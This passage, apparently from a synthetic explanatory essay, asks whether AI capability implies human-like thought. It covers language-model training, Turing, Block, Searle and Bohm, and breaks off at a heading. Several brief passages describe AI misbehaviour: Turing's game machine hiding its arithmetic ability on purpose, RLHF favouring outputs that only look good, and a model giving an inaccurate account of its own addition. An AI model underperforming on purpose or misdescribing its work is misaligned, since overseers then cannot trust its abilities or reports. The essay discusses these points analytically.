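# AI Capability and Human-like Thought: Intelligence as Perception and the Limits of Human-Generated Data

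## What the question asks and how language models are trained

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of human writing to continue a text. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and do mathematics. As these systems have improved, two claims about them have become common, and people often confuse the two. One is that a system able to do what thinking people do must think as they do. The other is that a system that learns from people, or that people judge, cannot think more deeply than people can. An older idea, that intelligence consists less in working things out than in perceiving what matters in a situation, complicates both claims.

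GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that runs up to research mathematics, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It does badly on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests what people take in from a glance at a picture or a short video. Typical questions are whether a car will fit through the gap between parked ones, or who in a room holds the unspoken authority. People scored 93.1% and Astra 53.6%, according to a Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly higher than Astra, at 55.4%, on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which built the test with the start-up Elorian, but the difference is within the margin of error.

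The same news report attributes 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to missed visual cues and only 5% to faulty logic. One could conclude that Astra does not really think, but one could equally say that it is very good at mathematics and sees poorly. The right description depends on whether noticing the toddler near the stairs is part of intelligence or only an input to it. Neither score shows whether Astra's mathematics goes deeper than that of the mathematicians whose work it learned from.

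### Two claims

The *identity claim* is that sufficient capability is, or guarantees, human-like thought. The *ceiling claim* is that a system that depends on human data or judgement cannot think more deeply than humans.

Surpassing people and thinking like them are different things, and a system could do either without the other. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that although chess takes people a lot of mental effort, it reduces largely to brute-force search. A program that examines millions of positions a second can beat every living player, though no player thinks that way. Conversely, a perfect software copy of an ordinary accountant, running at her speed, would think just as a person does but would be no better than she is at anything.

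An argument against one claim therefore doesn't refute the other. If someone showed that a model reaches its answers by thoroughly alien means, that would count against the identity claim, but the ceiling claim could still hold, because an alien process can be shallow. If a model trained on human writing came up with a new and fertile mathematical concept, that would count against the ceiling claim without showing whether the model got there as a mathematician would. The familiar argument "it learned everything from us, so it thinks like us, so it can't outthink us" needs separate support for each of its two steps. A model might learn from people's output without reproducing the process behind it, and even if it did think like people, it might go further than they have.

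### Capability, thought and depth

*Capability* means what a system can reliably accomplish, measured by results and not by how it gets them. The best-known attempt to build a whole theory of intelligence on results is Legg and Hutter's. Their informal definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version adds up the agent's success over all computable environments:

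Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, that motivates these weights. The choice of weights matters because "simple" in the formula means short to program, which differs from easy for a person. Any driver can judge a gap between parked cars, but the program that describes the scene is long. K is also impossible to compute in general, so researchers measure capability on particular tasks.

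Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and accept that an agent might succeed through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large look-up table. This is a reasonable way to define capability, but it does not establish whether the agent thinks as people do.

Even a test of results measures the capability of a model together with the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. With a different software layer, it scored 99.9%.

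*Human-like thought* means reaching results by processes that resemble those of people, with similar concepts, generalisation and errors. *FriendBench* (2026), which compares how well people and models can tell from recordings whether two people know each other, shows how this differs from capability. The best models match people on overall accuracy. But people do better when they can see the pair as well as hear them, whereas the top model score is 66.7% with or without the picture. The models also behave as though strangers were more common and need more evidence before answering "familiar". Human and machine judgements are still related, so resemblance is a matter of degree. Resemblance is also much harder to establish than a score. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) finds the model impressive but complains that outsiders know little about how it works.

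*Depth of thought* is the ability to form new concepts, explanations and questions. It differs from breadth of knowledge, which a library has, and from speed, since trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually turn up the right one without much intelligence, as Legg and Hutter observe. It also differs from accuracy. A student can get every exercise in a calculus textbook right without the depth it took to first work out what a rate of change at an instant could mean. A score of 98% on very hard problems that other people posed is evidence of accuracy. It may also be evidence of depth if the solutions needed new ideas, but the score alone doesn't show whether they did.

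"Human depth" is also ambiguous. It could mean the depth reached by the average writer of the training text, by the best individual, or by people collectively. The ceiling claim is interesting only in the second and third senses, since few people doubt that a model can outdo the average writer at something.

Whether any such system is conscious is a further question, which neither claim settles.

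### Pretraining

The ceiling claim speaks of dependence on people, and the force of that word changes from one stage of training to the next.

A language model works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely how likely it is to come next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. (The software can also favour the most probable token more strongly than its probability alone would, which engineers call low-temperature sampling.)

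The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random, so its predictions are useless at first. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", where "deserved" and "expected" are likely next words and "grapes" is unlikely. A training program feeds the model the beginning and compares its probabilities for the next word with the word that actually follows. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to change each parameter so that the actual word gets a higher probability next time. Engineers repeat this over web pages, books, transcripts and whatever else they can collect. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*.

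The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigned it probability 1, and adds a lot if the model confidently predicted a different token.

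Suppose ten people have written Mitchell's sentence, six continuing with "deserved" and four with "expected". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or about 0.67. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303, or about 0.98. The second model does worse even though it gives the more common word a higher probability. Pretraining pushes a model to match the full range of what people write, both foolish and wise, and the loss formula has no term for whether a continuation is true. This explains much of the ceiling claim's appeal.

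But the formula doesn't require the text to come from people. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order. A solving algorithm produced the solutions, which Bhatia wrote out as strings of tokens. On 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards, the model played exactly the algorithm's moves. Given a board one move from solved, it failed, and put more than 97% probability on its first wrong moves. Random shuffling almost never produces such a board, so errors there had added almost nothing to the model's training loss. The objective trains a model to imitate whatever is in the data. People supply the data for language models, mostly as text they wrote for one another and for their own reasons.

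### Demonstrations and ratings

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer, because its training text includes lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The models are long obsolete, but the paper is unusually exact about what people did in that process.

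OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. They first wrote good replies to prompts that came from customers or from the contractors themselves, which produced about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations. The model then learned to predict the contractors' replies token by token, much as in its earlier training. People still supply the examples at this stage, but they write them specifically for training and also decide which tasks the examples should cover.

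The next stage was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each output a score, r. In the usual form of this method, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a rater prefers an output with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. The language model then wrote outputs for about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored these outputs, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to raise the expected score.

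Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The measure of success was human preference, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences came mostly from their own labellers and researchers. According to Mitchell, companies now employ thousands of people for such work.

Training on ratings relies on people's ability to judge outputs, whereas training on examples relies on their ability to produce them. Someone who could never write a decent sonnet can often pick the better of two. Raters can therefore steer a model towards outputs that none of them could have produced, as long as they can recognise good ones. Where raters cannot tell good outputs from bad, their ratings are unreliable, and training may favour outputs that only look good.

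### Mechanical checks

A *verifiable reward* replaces the rater with a mechanical check: a proof checker, a test suite for software, the result of a game. Mathematics suits this well because answers are right or wrong and models can learn from their mistakes, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains. The model makes many attempts at a problem. If two out of sixteen pass the check, training makes the steps in those two more probable and the steps in the others less so. In symbols, training raises

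J = E[r(x, y)]

where x is a task, y is the model's attempt at it, r is the reward, and E is the average over tasks and attempts. RLHF has the same core objective, with r coming from the reward model. In neither case does the formula contain an answer that a person wrote, whereas the cross-entropy loss in pretraining consists of nothing but comparisons with existing text.

Usually, people still choose the problems and build the checker, and the model making the attempts has already been trained on a large amount of human text. A checker can also miss errors, so a program can pass a test suite and still have a fault that the tests don't cover. But an attempt can succeed without resembling anything in the human record and without any person finding it convincing.

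Current models combine these stages. OpenAI, for example, attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. "Trained on human text" fairly describes a base model, but it leaves out part of how the systems people use are trained. People contribute examples, ratings, tasks and checkers, and the limits of one kind of contribution may not apply to the others.

| Stage | What people supply | What training compares the output with | What people need not supply |
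|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Examples: text written for other purposes | The token that actually comes next | Any judgement of the model's output |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Examples made to order, and the choice of tasks | A person's reply to the same prompt | Ratings |
| RLHF | Ratings, and the choice of tasks | A prediction of what raters prefer | A model answer |
| Verifiable rewards | Tasks and checkers | The result of a mechanical check | A model answer, or an opinion of the output |

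## Whether doing a task well amounts to thinking

Nobody has direct access to another person's mind. A teacher decides whether a pupil has understood fractions from what the pupil says and writes, and most people find that reasonable. The usual case for crediting machines with thought extends this practice:

1. People credit one another with thought on the strength of what they do and say.
2. A machine can do and say the same things.
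3. So people should credit the machine with thought too.

The identity claim needs the further premise that the machine's thought resembles human thought. One can accept the first three lines without it, which is roughly what the argument's best-known defender did.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to answer, with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. The new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. The players communicate by typing so that the machine isn't judged on its voice or appearance.

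One of Turing's sample questions for the imitation game asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. The game therefore rewards resemblance to a person, and a machine may have to hide some of its capability to win.

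Turing defends the first premise in a reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon who had said that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing answers that, by this standard, the only way to know that anyone thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing about it for ever, people keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also compares the game to an oral examination, which tests whether a student understands something or has merely memorised it. In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Such answers are convincing because the writer could hardly have prepared for every question of this kind.

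Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this a very strong objection to the imitation game, because such a machine might fail it, but he answered that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. He was offering a sufficient condition for thought, so failing the game is little evidence that a machine can't think. He never claimed that passing would show that a machine thinks as people do, and it doesn't.

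Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People still disagree about whether language models have passed his test. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) says this is partly because there is no single Turing Test. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary user who isn't looking for differences may accept a system that an expert would soon recognize as a machine. Rapaport thinks it is better to ask whether any system consistently passes many such tests before many judges.

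Rapaport also argues that what intelligence is matters less than whether people think a system has it. That may be right about how a society will come to treat these systems, but it doesn't support the identity claim, because people's readiness to treat a system as intelligent is poor evidence of how it reaches its answers.

### Block's machine

Human judges are a weak point in Turing's imitation game because they can credit a machine with intelligence it lacks. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and returning stock replies. If a user mentioned a father, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges can also reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

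In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block removed the judge from the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" could be defined without relying on the idea of intelligence. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. A capacity works better than a tendency in this definition because someone who is paralysed or playing dumb still has the capacity.

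Block then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and puts the list on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for the whole hour without giving a foolish reply, but on Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any good puns.

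Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The processing need not be like ours. He asks the reader to imagine Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on different principles from ours, as if an engineer had made different design choices. For instance, one design might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another might first translate them into a logical notation. Block argues that it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent because of such differences.

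The two examples considerably weaken the identity claim, because the tape machine behaves intelligently without thinking, and the Martians do think, but not in the way people do.

Block denies that his reasoning implies every machine has only its makers' intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is even if the parents worked hard to develop it. This matters for language models because people wrote the text they learned from but did not write their replies in advance. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's paper, makes a different criticism. It argues that, contrary to Block, the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine shows its lack of intelligence, not its inner processes.

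A more serious difficulty is the size of the list. Block uses an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim.

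That reply works against a definition of thinking based on behaviour, but people who judge a machine by its conversation usually treat behaviour as evidence about a machine that someone has built. Nobody can build the tape, because a list of all possible conversations would be too long. GPT-3 has only about 10^11 parameters, so its replies did not come from such a list. If a machine keeps coping with questions that nobody anticipated, it must be working out its answers from something much smaller.

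Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to prevent a search from growing exponentially. Block answered that anyone who makes this a condition of intelligence has conceded his point that intelligence depends on inner processing. He also found the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to delay exponential growth for long enough, a smaller list combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might pass a short test. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, people may not qualify either.

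Behaviour is evidence about process, but good conversation rules out only the crudest processes. In practice, the worry is that a system may be partly looking up its answers. In her essay for The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes how GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that the earlier problems were in the data. She also describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Anyone who inferred from these high scores that the systems were reasoning about code or examining skin would have been at least partly wrong. Testing systems on new problems can expose such shortcuts.

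### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against a view he called "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people know that he didn't, and the program used stored information about restaurants to give the same answer.

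Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules become so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer would do if it ran these rules as a program, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

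The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese by doing so. The second is that Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. The argument concludes that strong AI is false.

People often mention Searle's argument together with Block's, but the two philosophers reject different inferences. Block argues that good behaviour does not guarantee the right kind of process. Searle argues that no program is enough for understanding, however good it is and however closely it follows what people do. He says explicitly that his point is not that different programs can produce the same behaviour.

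In the brain simulator reply to Searle, a program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces answers in Chinese, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand the language. If he is right, showing that a language model goes through exactly the same steps as a person would not prove that it understands.

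Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that do. In his view, brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, and whether some other material has such powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But Searle doesn't identify which property of brains produces understanding, so it is hard to know what an investigator should look for in anything else.

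The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

This answer assumes that any understanding in his head would have to be his. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, rejected that assumption in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He argued that the process the man carries out may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, provided that certain other conditions for understanding hold. McCarthy called the man Mr Hyde and the process Dr Jekyll.

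According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole supports the same reply with an example conversation. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be Searle's, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. So if anybody understands the questions, it isn't him. The program might even answer in Korean too, with different memories and a denial that it knows any Chinese. We couldn't infer from Searle's ignorance of both languages whether anyone else understood them.

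This reply seems to break the argument as it stands, because the man's not understanding doesn't imply that nothing there understands. Searle objects that the reply begs the question, since the only reason to suppose that a second mind exists is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is what is in dispute. He adds that one can also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks that stomachs understand. He is right that the reply doesn't establish any understanding, but it does take away his proof that there is none.

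Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that large language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. The models' success alone can't do that, because Searle allowed for perfect answers from the start. Another reply to Searle puts the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, which raises the separate question of how words connect to the world.

Block and Searle still disagree about whether the right organisation is enough for thought. Searle holds that the organisation of a program could never be enough. Block thinks that some systems of homunculi, little men who shuffle symbols by following rules, would be intelligent. He thinks others would not be, because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states. On his view, finding out how a system works inside could therefore help to decide whether it is intelligent.

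### Strange intelligence

Even if a machine thinks, it may not have the combinations of abilities familiar from people. Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing AI on a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success in achieving goals across many environments. But they argue that combining these successes into one number requires arbitrary choices about how much each one counts. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, might give it a very different score.

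Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. In these terms, the identity claim is that enough capability guarantees inward familiarity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead expect AI to be unfamiliar, with superhuman ability in some things and less ability than people in others. Even within a single field, they expect it to be liable to combine great insight with mistakes that few people would make.

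Their main example comes from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a network that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared such networks to a Potemkin village because they work on ordinary pictures but fail on others. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues later found that the networks respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. On this reading, the network has learned something real, though different from what a person learns. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several lineages and works somewhat differently in each. They argue that a network that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but that optical illusions show people have blind spots too, and no one takes those illusions as evidence that people lack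 general intelligence.

The argument also counts against enthusiasts. In people, a high IQ score may go with a wider set of abilities, but that is a correlation within one species, and a machine with the same score may have none of those other abilities. Much of the everyday appeal of the identity claim depends on ignoring this. When a system solves a hard mathematics problem, people naturally expect it to have all of a mathematician's other abilities, including noticing a toddler near the stairs.

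Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that odd failures *on their own* do not disprove great general intelligence. Without that qualification, their view would protect any system from criticism, whatever its pattern of failures. By their own definition, a system that solves a problem but fails when someone rewords it has succeeded in a narrower range of environments than its score suggested. Many failures on problems similar to those a system has solved are therefore much stronger evidence against its general intelligence than one strange mistake.

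### What uneven ability is evidence of

Mitchell has mistakes of this second kind in mind. One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, but he still has 190 in total, regardless of their size. Researchers at Apple found that several models did substantially worse when irrelevant details like this were added to problems they could otherwise solve.

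Mitchell observes that people who have one skill often have similar skills, but that this is often not true of current AI systems. She takes this unevenness, along with the systems' inconsistency about what is true, as evidence that their inner models of the world, if they have any, "are not like ours". She suspects this is partly because they learn from language without having a body or desires.

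Mitchell and the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel all expect a machine's inner workings to differ from a person's. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect uneven abilities from an unfamiliar kind of intelligence, and they warn against using that unevenness to rank machines below people. Mitchell treats it as a weakness that test scores conceal. These views can both be right, because someone deciding whether to let a model do the accounts needs to know about such weaknesses whether or not intelligence has a single scale.

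Mitchell's argument relies on errors, which are better evidence about process than successes are, though it may look like the inference from behaviour to process that Block attacked. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so many different methods will produce it. It has countless wrong answers, so two systems that keep giving the same wrong ones probably have something in common. If their mistakes differ systematically, they probably work differently or have learned from different things.

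Bhatia's puzzle-solving model failed one move from the solution because of a gap in its experience. A person who could solve a thoroughly scrambled board wouldn't need special practice at the last move, so the gap also shows that the model had not learned the game the way a person does. Irrelevant numbers like the one in the kiwi problem also mislead schoolchildren, so a fair comparison would require giving people the same altered problems.

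Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." Human-like thought, as defined here, includes generalising as people do, so if he is right, the remark counts directly against the identity claim. Sutskever is not a general sceptic, since in 2023 he argued that a network trained to predict text learns a model of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. The two opinions are consistent, because a system could represent a great deal about the world and still apply little of it to an unfamiliar case. But the remark is an expert's impression of the systems of that time, not a measurement. Astra's score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 is one reason to think the weakness may not be permanent.

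### Looking at the process itself

Errors are indirect evidence of how a model produces its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tried to observe the process more directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They built a partial substitute for the model's internal machinery out of units called features, each of which responds to something a person can often recognise, such as a number that ends in 6. Then they mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt. To check the map, they suppressed or strengthened features in the model itself and watched how the output changed.

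Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the sum from the rough sizes of the numbers. The other used only the last digits, so 6 and 9 gave a sum ending in 5, much as if the model had looked it up in a small table. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens.

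Anyone who relied on the model's explanation would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model added the way a schoolchild does. The explanation's inaccuracy is not very surprising, since the model's training text is full of people explaining how to carry the one and contains no descriptions of the model's own workings.

Whether the model's actual process is unlike a person's is harder to say. Most adults also know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, and have a sense of roughly how large a sum should be. People also give tidy accounts of their own reasoning that don't match what they did. Combining the estimate with the last digit, without ever carrying, looks more foreign. The study also found that the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was active in quite different settings, such as working out the year in which a volume of a journal appeared. A small table with many uses is very different from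 the list of ready-made answers in Block's machine. However, the evidence comes from one model that is now old, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes a language model trained to behave as people do. Binz and colleagues, working in psychology, took Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did, and in nearly all the experiments it also outperformed the models psychologists had designed for those tasks. It still predicted well when the researchers changed the story in which a task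 was set. The further training also made the model's internal activity better at predicting people's brain scans, although it used no brain data.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that predicting what people choose is different from choosing as they do. They reported that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. A model of human memory should fail that test as people do. People fail because they are severely limited in how much they can hold in mind at once, and Centaur seems to lack that limit.

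Centaur reproduces many human mistakes, and shared mistakes are better evidence of human-like thinking than shared successes. But the researchers trained it to match human choices, including mistakes, so the agreement is less telling than it would be without that training. The similarity to brain scans is more interesting because Centaur wasn't trained to match them. However, it shows only that some of the information in the model corresponds to some brain activity, and very different procedures can use the same information.

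How alike two processes are also depends on how much detail is compared. If only results matter, a pocket calculator adds the way an accountant does. If cells and chemistry matter too, nothing without a brain could qualify, so Block's Martians would fail along with computers. People who ask whether a machine thinks as they do are mostly asking about something in between: which distinctions it makes, which steps it follows, and how its answers change when the problem changes. The addition study worked at that level, and even there the answer depends on how detailed the description is. Many people doing a sum in a shop would, like the model, fit the description "remembers that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 and estimates the rest". The model does not fit the description "carries the one", as a pupil at the blackboard does, even though its own explanation described that method.

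## Intelligence as insight: Bohm and Krishnamurti

The physicist David Bohm and the Indian-born public speaker Jiddu Krishnamurti thought that most human thinking is already mechanical, so a machine that reproduced all of it would still not be intelligent. They kept the word "intelligence" for a kind of perception, which they also called insight. Most arguments about whether machines think use ordinary human thinking as the standard, which Bohm and Krishnamurti considered too low.

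### Reading between

In *On Intelligence*, a dialogue with Krishnamurti recorded at Brockwood Park in England in October 1972, Bohm starts by tracing the word "intelligence" to the Latin *interlegere*, which he translates as "to read between". He suggests that thought is like the information in a book, and that intelligence has to read the book and see what it means. For example, a surgical manual may hold everything known about an operation, but the surgeon still has to see which page applies to the patient. The etymology is only an illustration, because *legere* also meant to gather or to choose, and the history of a word doesn't settle what it refers to.

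The image resembles Searle's Chinese room, in which a man gives correct answers that he doesn't understand. But Searle contrasted programs with brains, whereas Bohm and Krishnamurti make a distinction within the human mind.

Bohm distinguishes thought from intelligence in *Wholeness and the Implicate Order* (1980). He defines thought as the active response of memory, which includes emotional and muscular responses as well as intellectual ones. One of its earliest forms is a remembered image joined to a remembered pleasure or pain. Each response adds something to memory, which then shapes the next response. Memories can combine in new ways, but Bohm compares the results to the patterns in a kaleidoscope, which rearrange the same pieces of glass.

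Bohm argues that nothing in this process makes a thought suit the situation that prompted it. Seeing whether it does takes something that isn't mechanical, which he calls intelligence. Someone who has long worked on a puzzling problem may suddenly see that their whole way of thinking about it was irrelevant, and at the same moment see a different approach in which everything fits. Bohm calls this flash an act of perception, though what the person perceives is abstract: identity and difference, cause and effect, necessity and contingency. Another of his examples, quoted on the website McLuhan's New Sciences, is Newton's realisation that the moon moves according to the same order as a falling apple.

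Krishnamurti takes his examples from how people live. In the 1972 dialogue he says that people invented nationalism as a means of security. For him, intelligence is seeing that it doesn't provide security, and a person who has seen this then thinks differently. He also remarks that the delegates at a Labour Party conference he had been listening to were clever but thought only in terms of their own party and its rival. Bohm adds that people have long used a limited intelligence to build weapons for very unintelligent purposes. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, success at such purposes would count fully toward an agent's intelligence. For Bohm and Krishnamurti, intelligence involves seeing that an aim is foolish, and someone who pursues it brilliantly has failed to see this.

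### Krishnamurti on computers

Krishnamurti had been talking about machines since the 1950s. *Prophetic Vision of the Sage Who Saw the Challenge of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a booklet of his statements, includes a 1958 talk in which he expected machines to compose, write poems and translate books within a decade or two. In 1981 he told an audience in Madras that its members would be unemployed in ten or fifteen years. He was badly wrong about the dates, but his list of tasks looks less fanciful now.

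In a 1980 talk reprinted by the Krishnamurti Foundation, Krishnamurti describes a computer that loses to a chess master, stores the reason it lost, and after a few more games beats every master. He says people learn in the same way, by failing, remembering and gradually becoming expert. He concludes that there is no difference between the brain and the computer, and tells his listeners that if a machine can match the brain, "then we are not intelligent." His description of chess programs was inaccurate, since the strongest ones of the time relied mainly on searching through possible moves, but his point doesn't depend on chess. He thought a machine could in principle acquire any skill that people build up from experience.

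In *Intelligence, Computers and the Mechanical Mind*, someone objects that no computer has feelings. Krishnamurti replies that the brain is also the seat of fear and anxiety, that thought has created the whole psychological world out of knowledge, and that a computer can produce the same thing.

He did allow some exceptions. He said a computer can't see the beauty of Orion, or of the evening star alone in the sky, and in late 1981 he estimated that machines would take over ninety-five per cent of human thinking. These exceptions concern experience and are separate from his argument about insight. A machine that can't enjoy the stars might still notice that a question is confused, and plenty of people who love the stars never notice such confusion.

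Krishnamurti spoke most directly about artificial intelligence research to Asit Chandmal, an engineer who worked with Silicon Valley start-ups. The transcript, *Krishnamurti with Asit Chandmal*, is dated June 1982, but a book version of what is plainly the same conversation is dated December 1980. Krishnamurti tells him that computer scientists are studying thought because they assume it produces intelligence, and that they will therefore never find intelligence. He still expects them to make an artificial intelligence "which will be better than our intelligence", and says people may use it to destroy the world.

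### The argument
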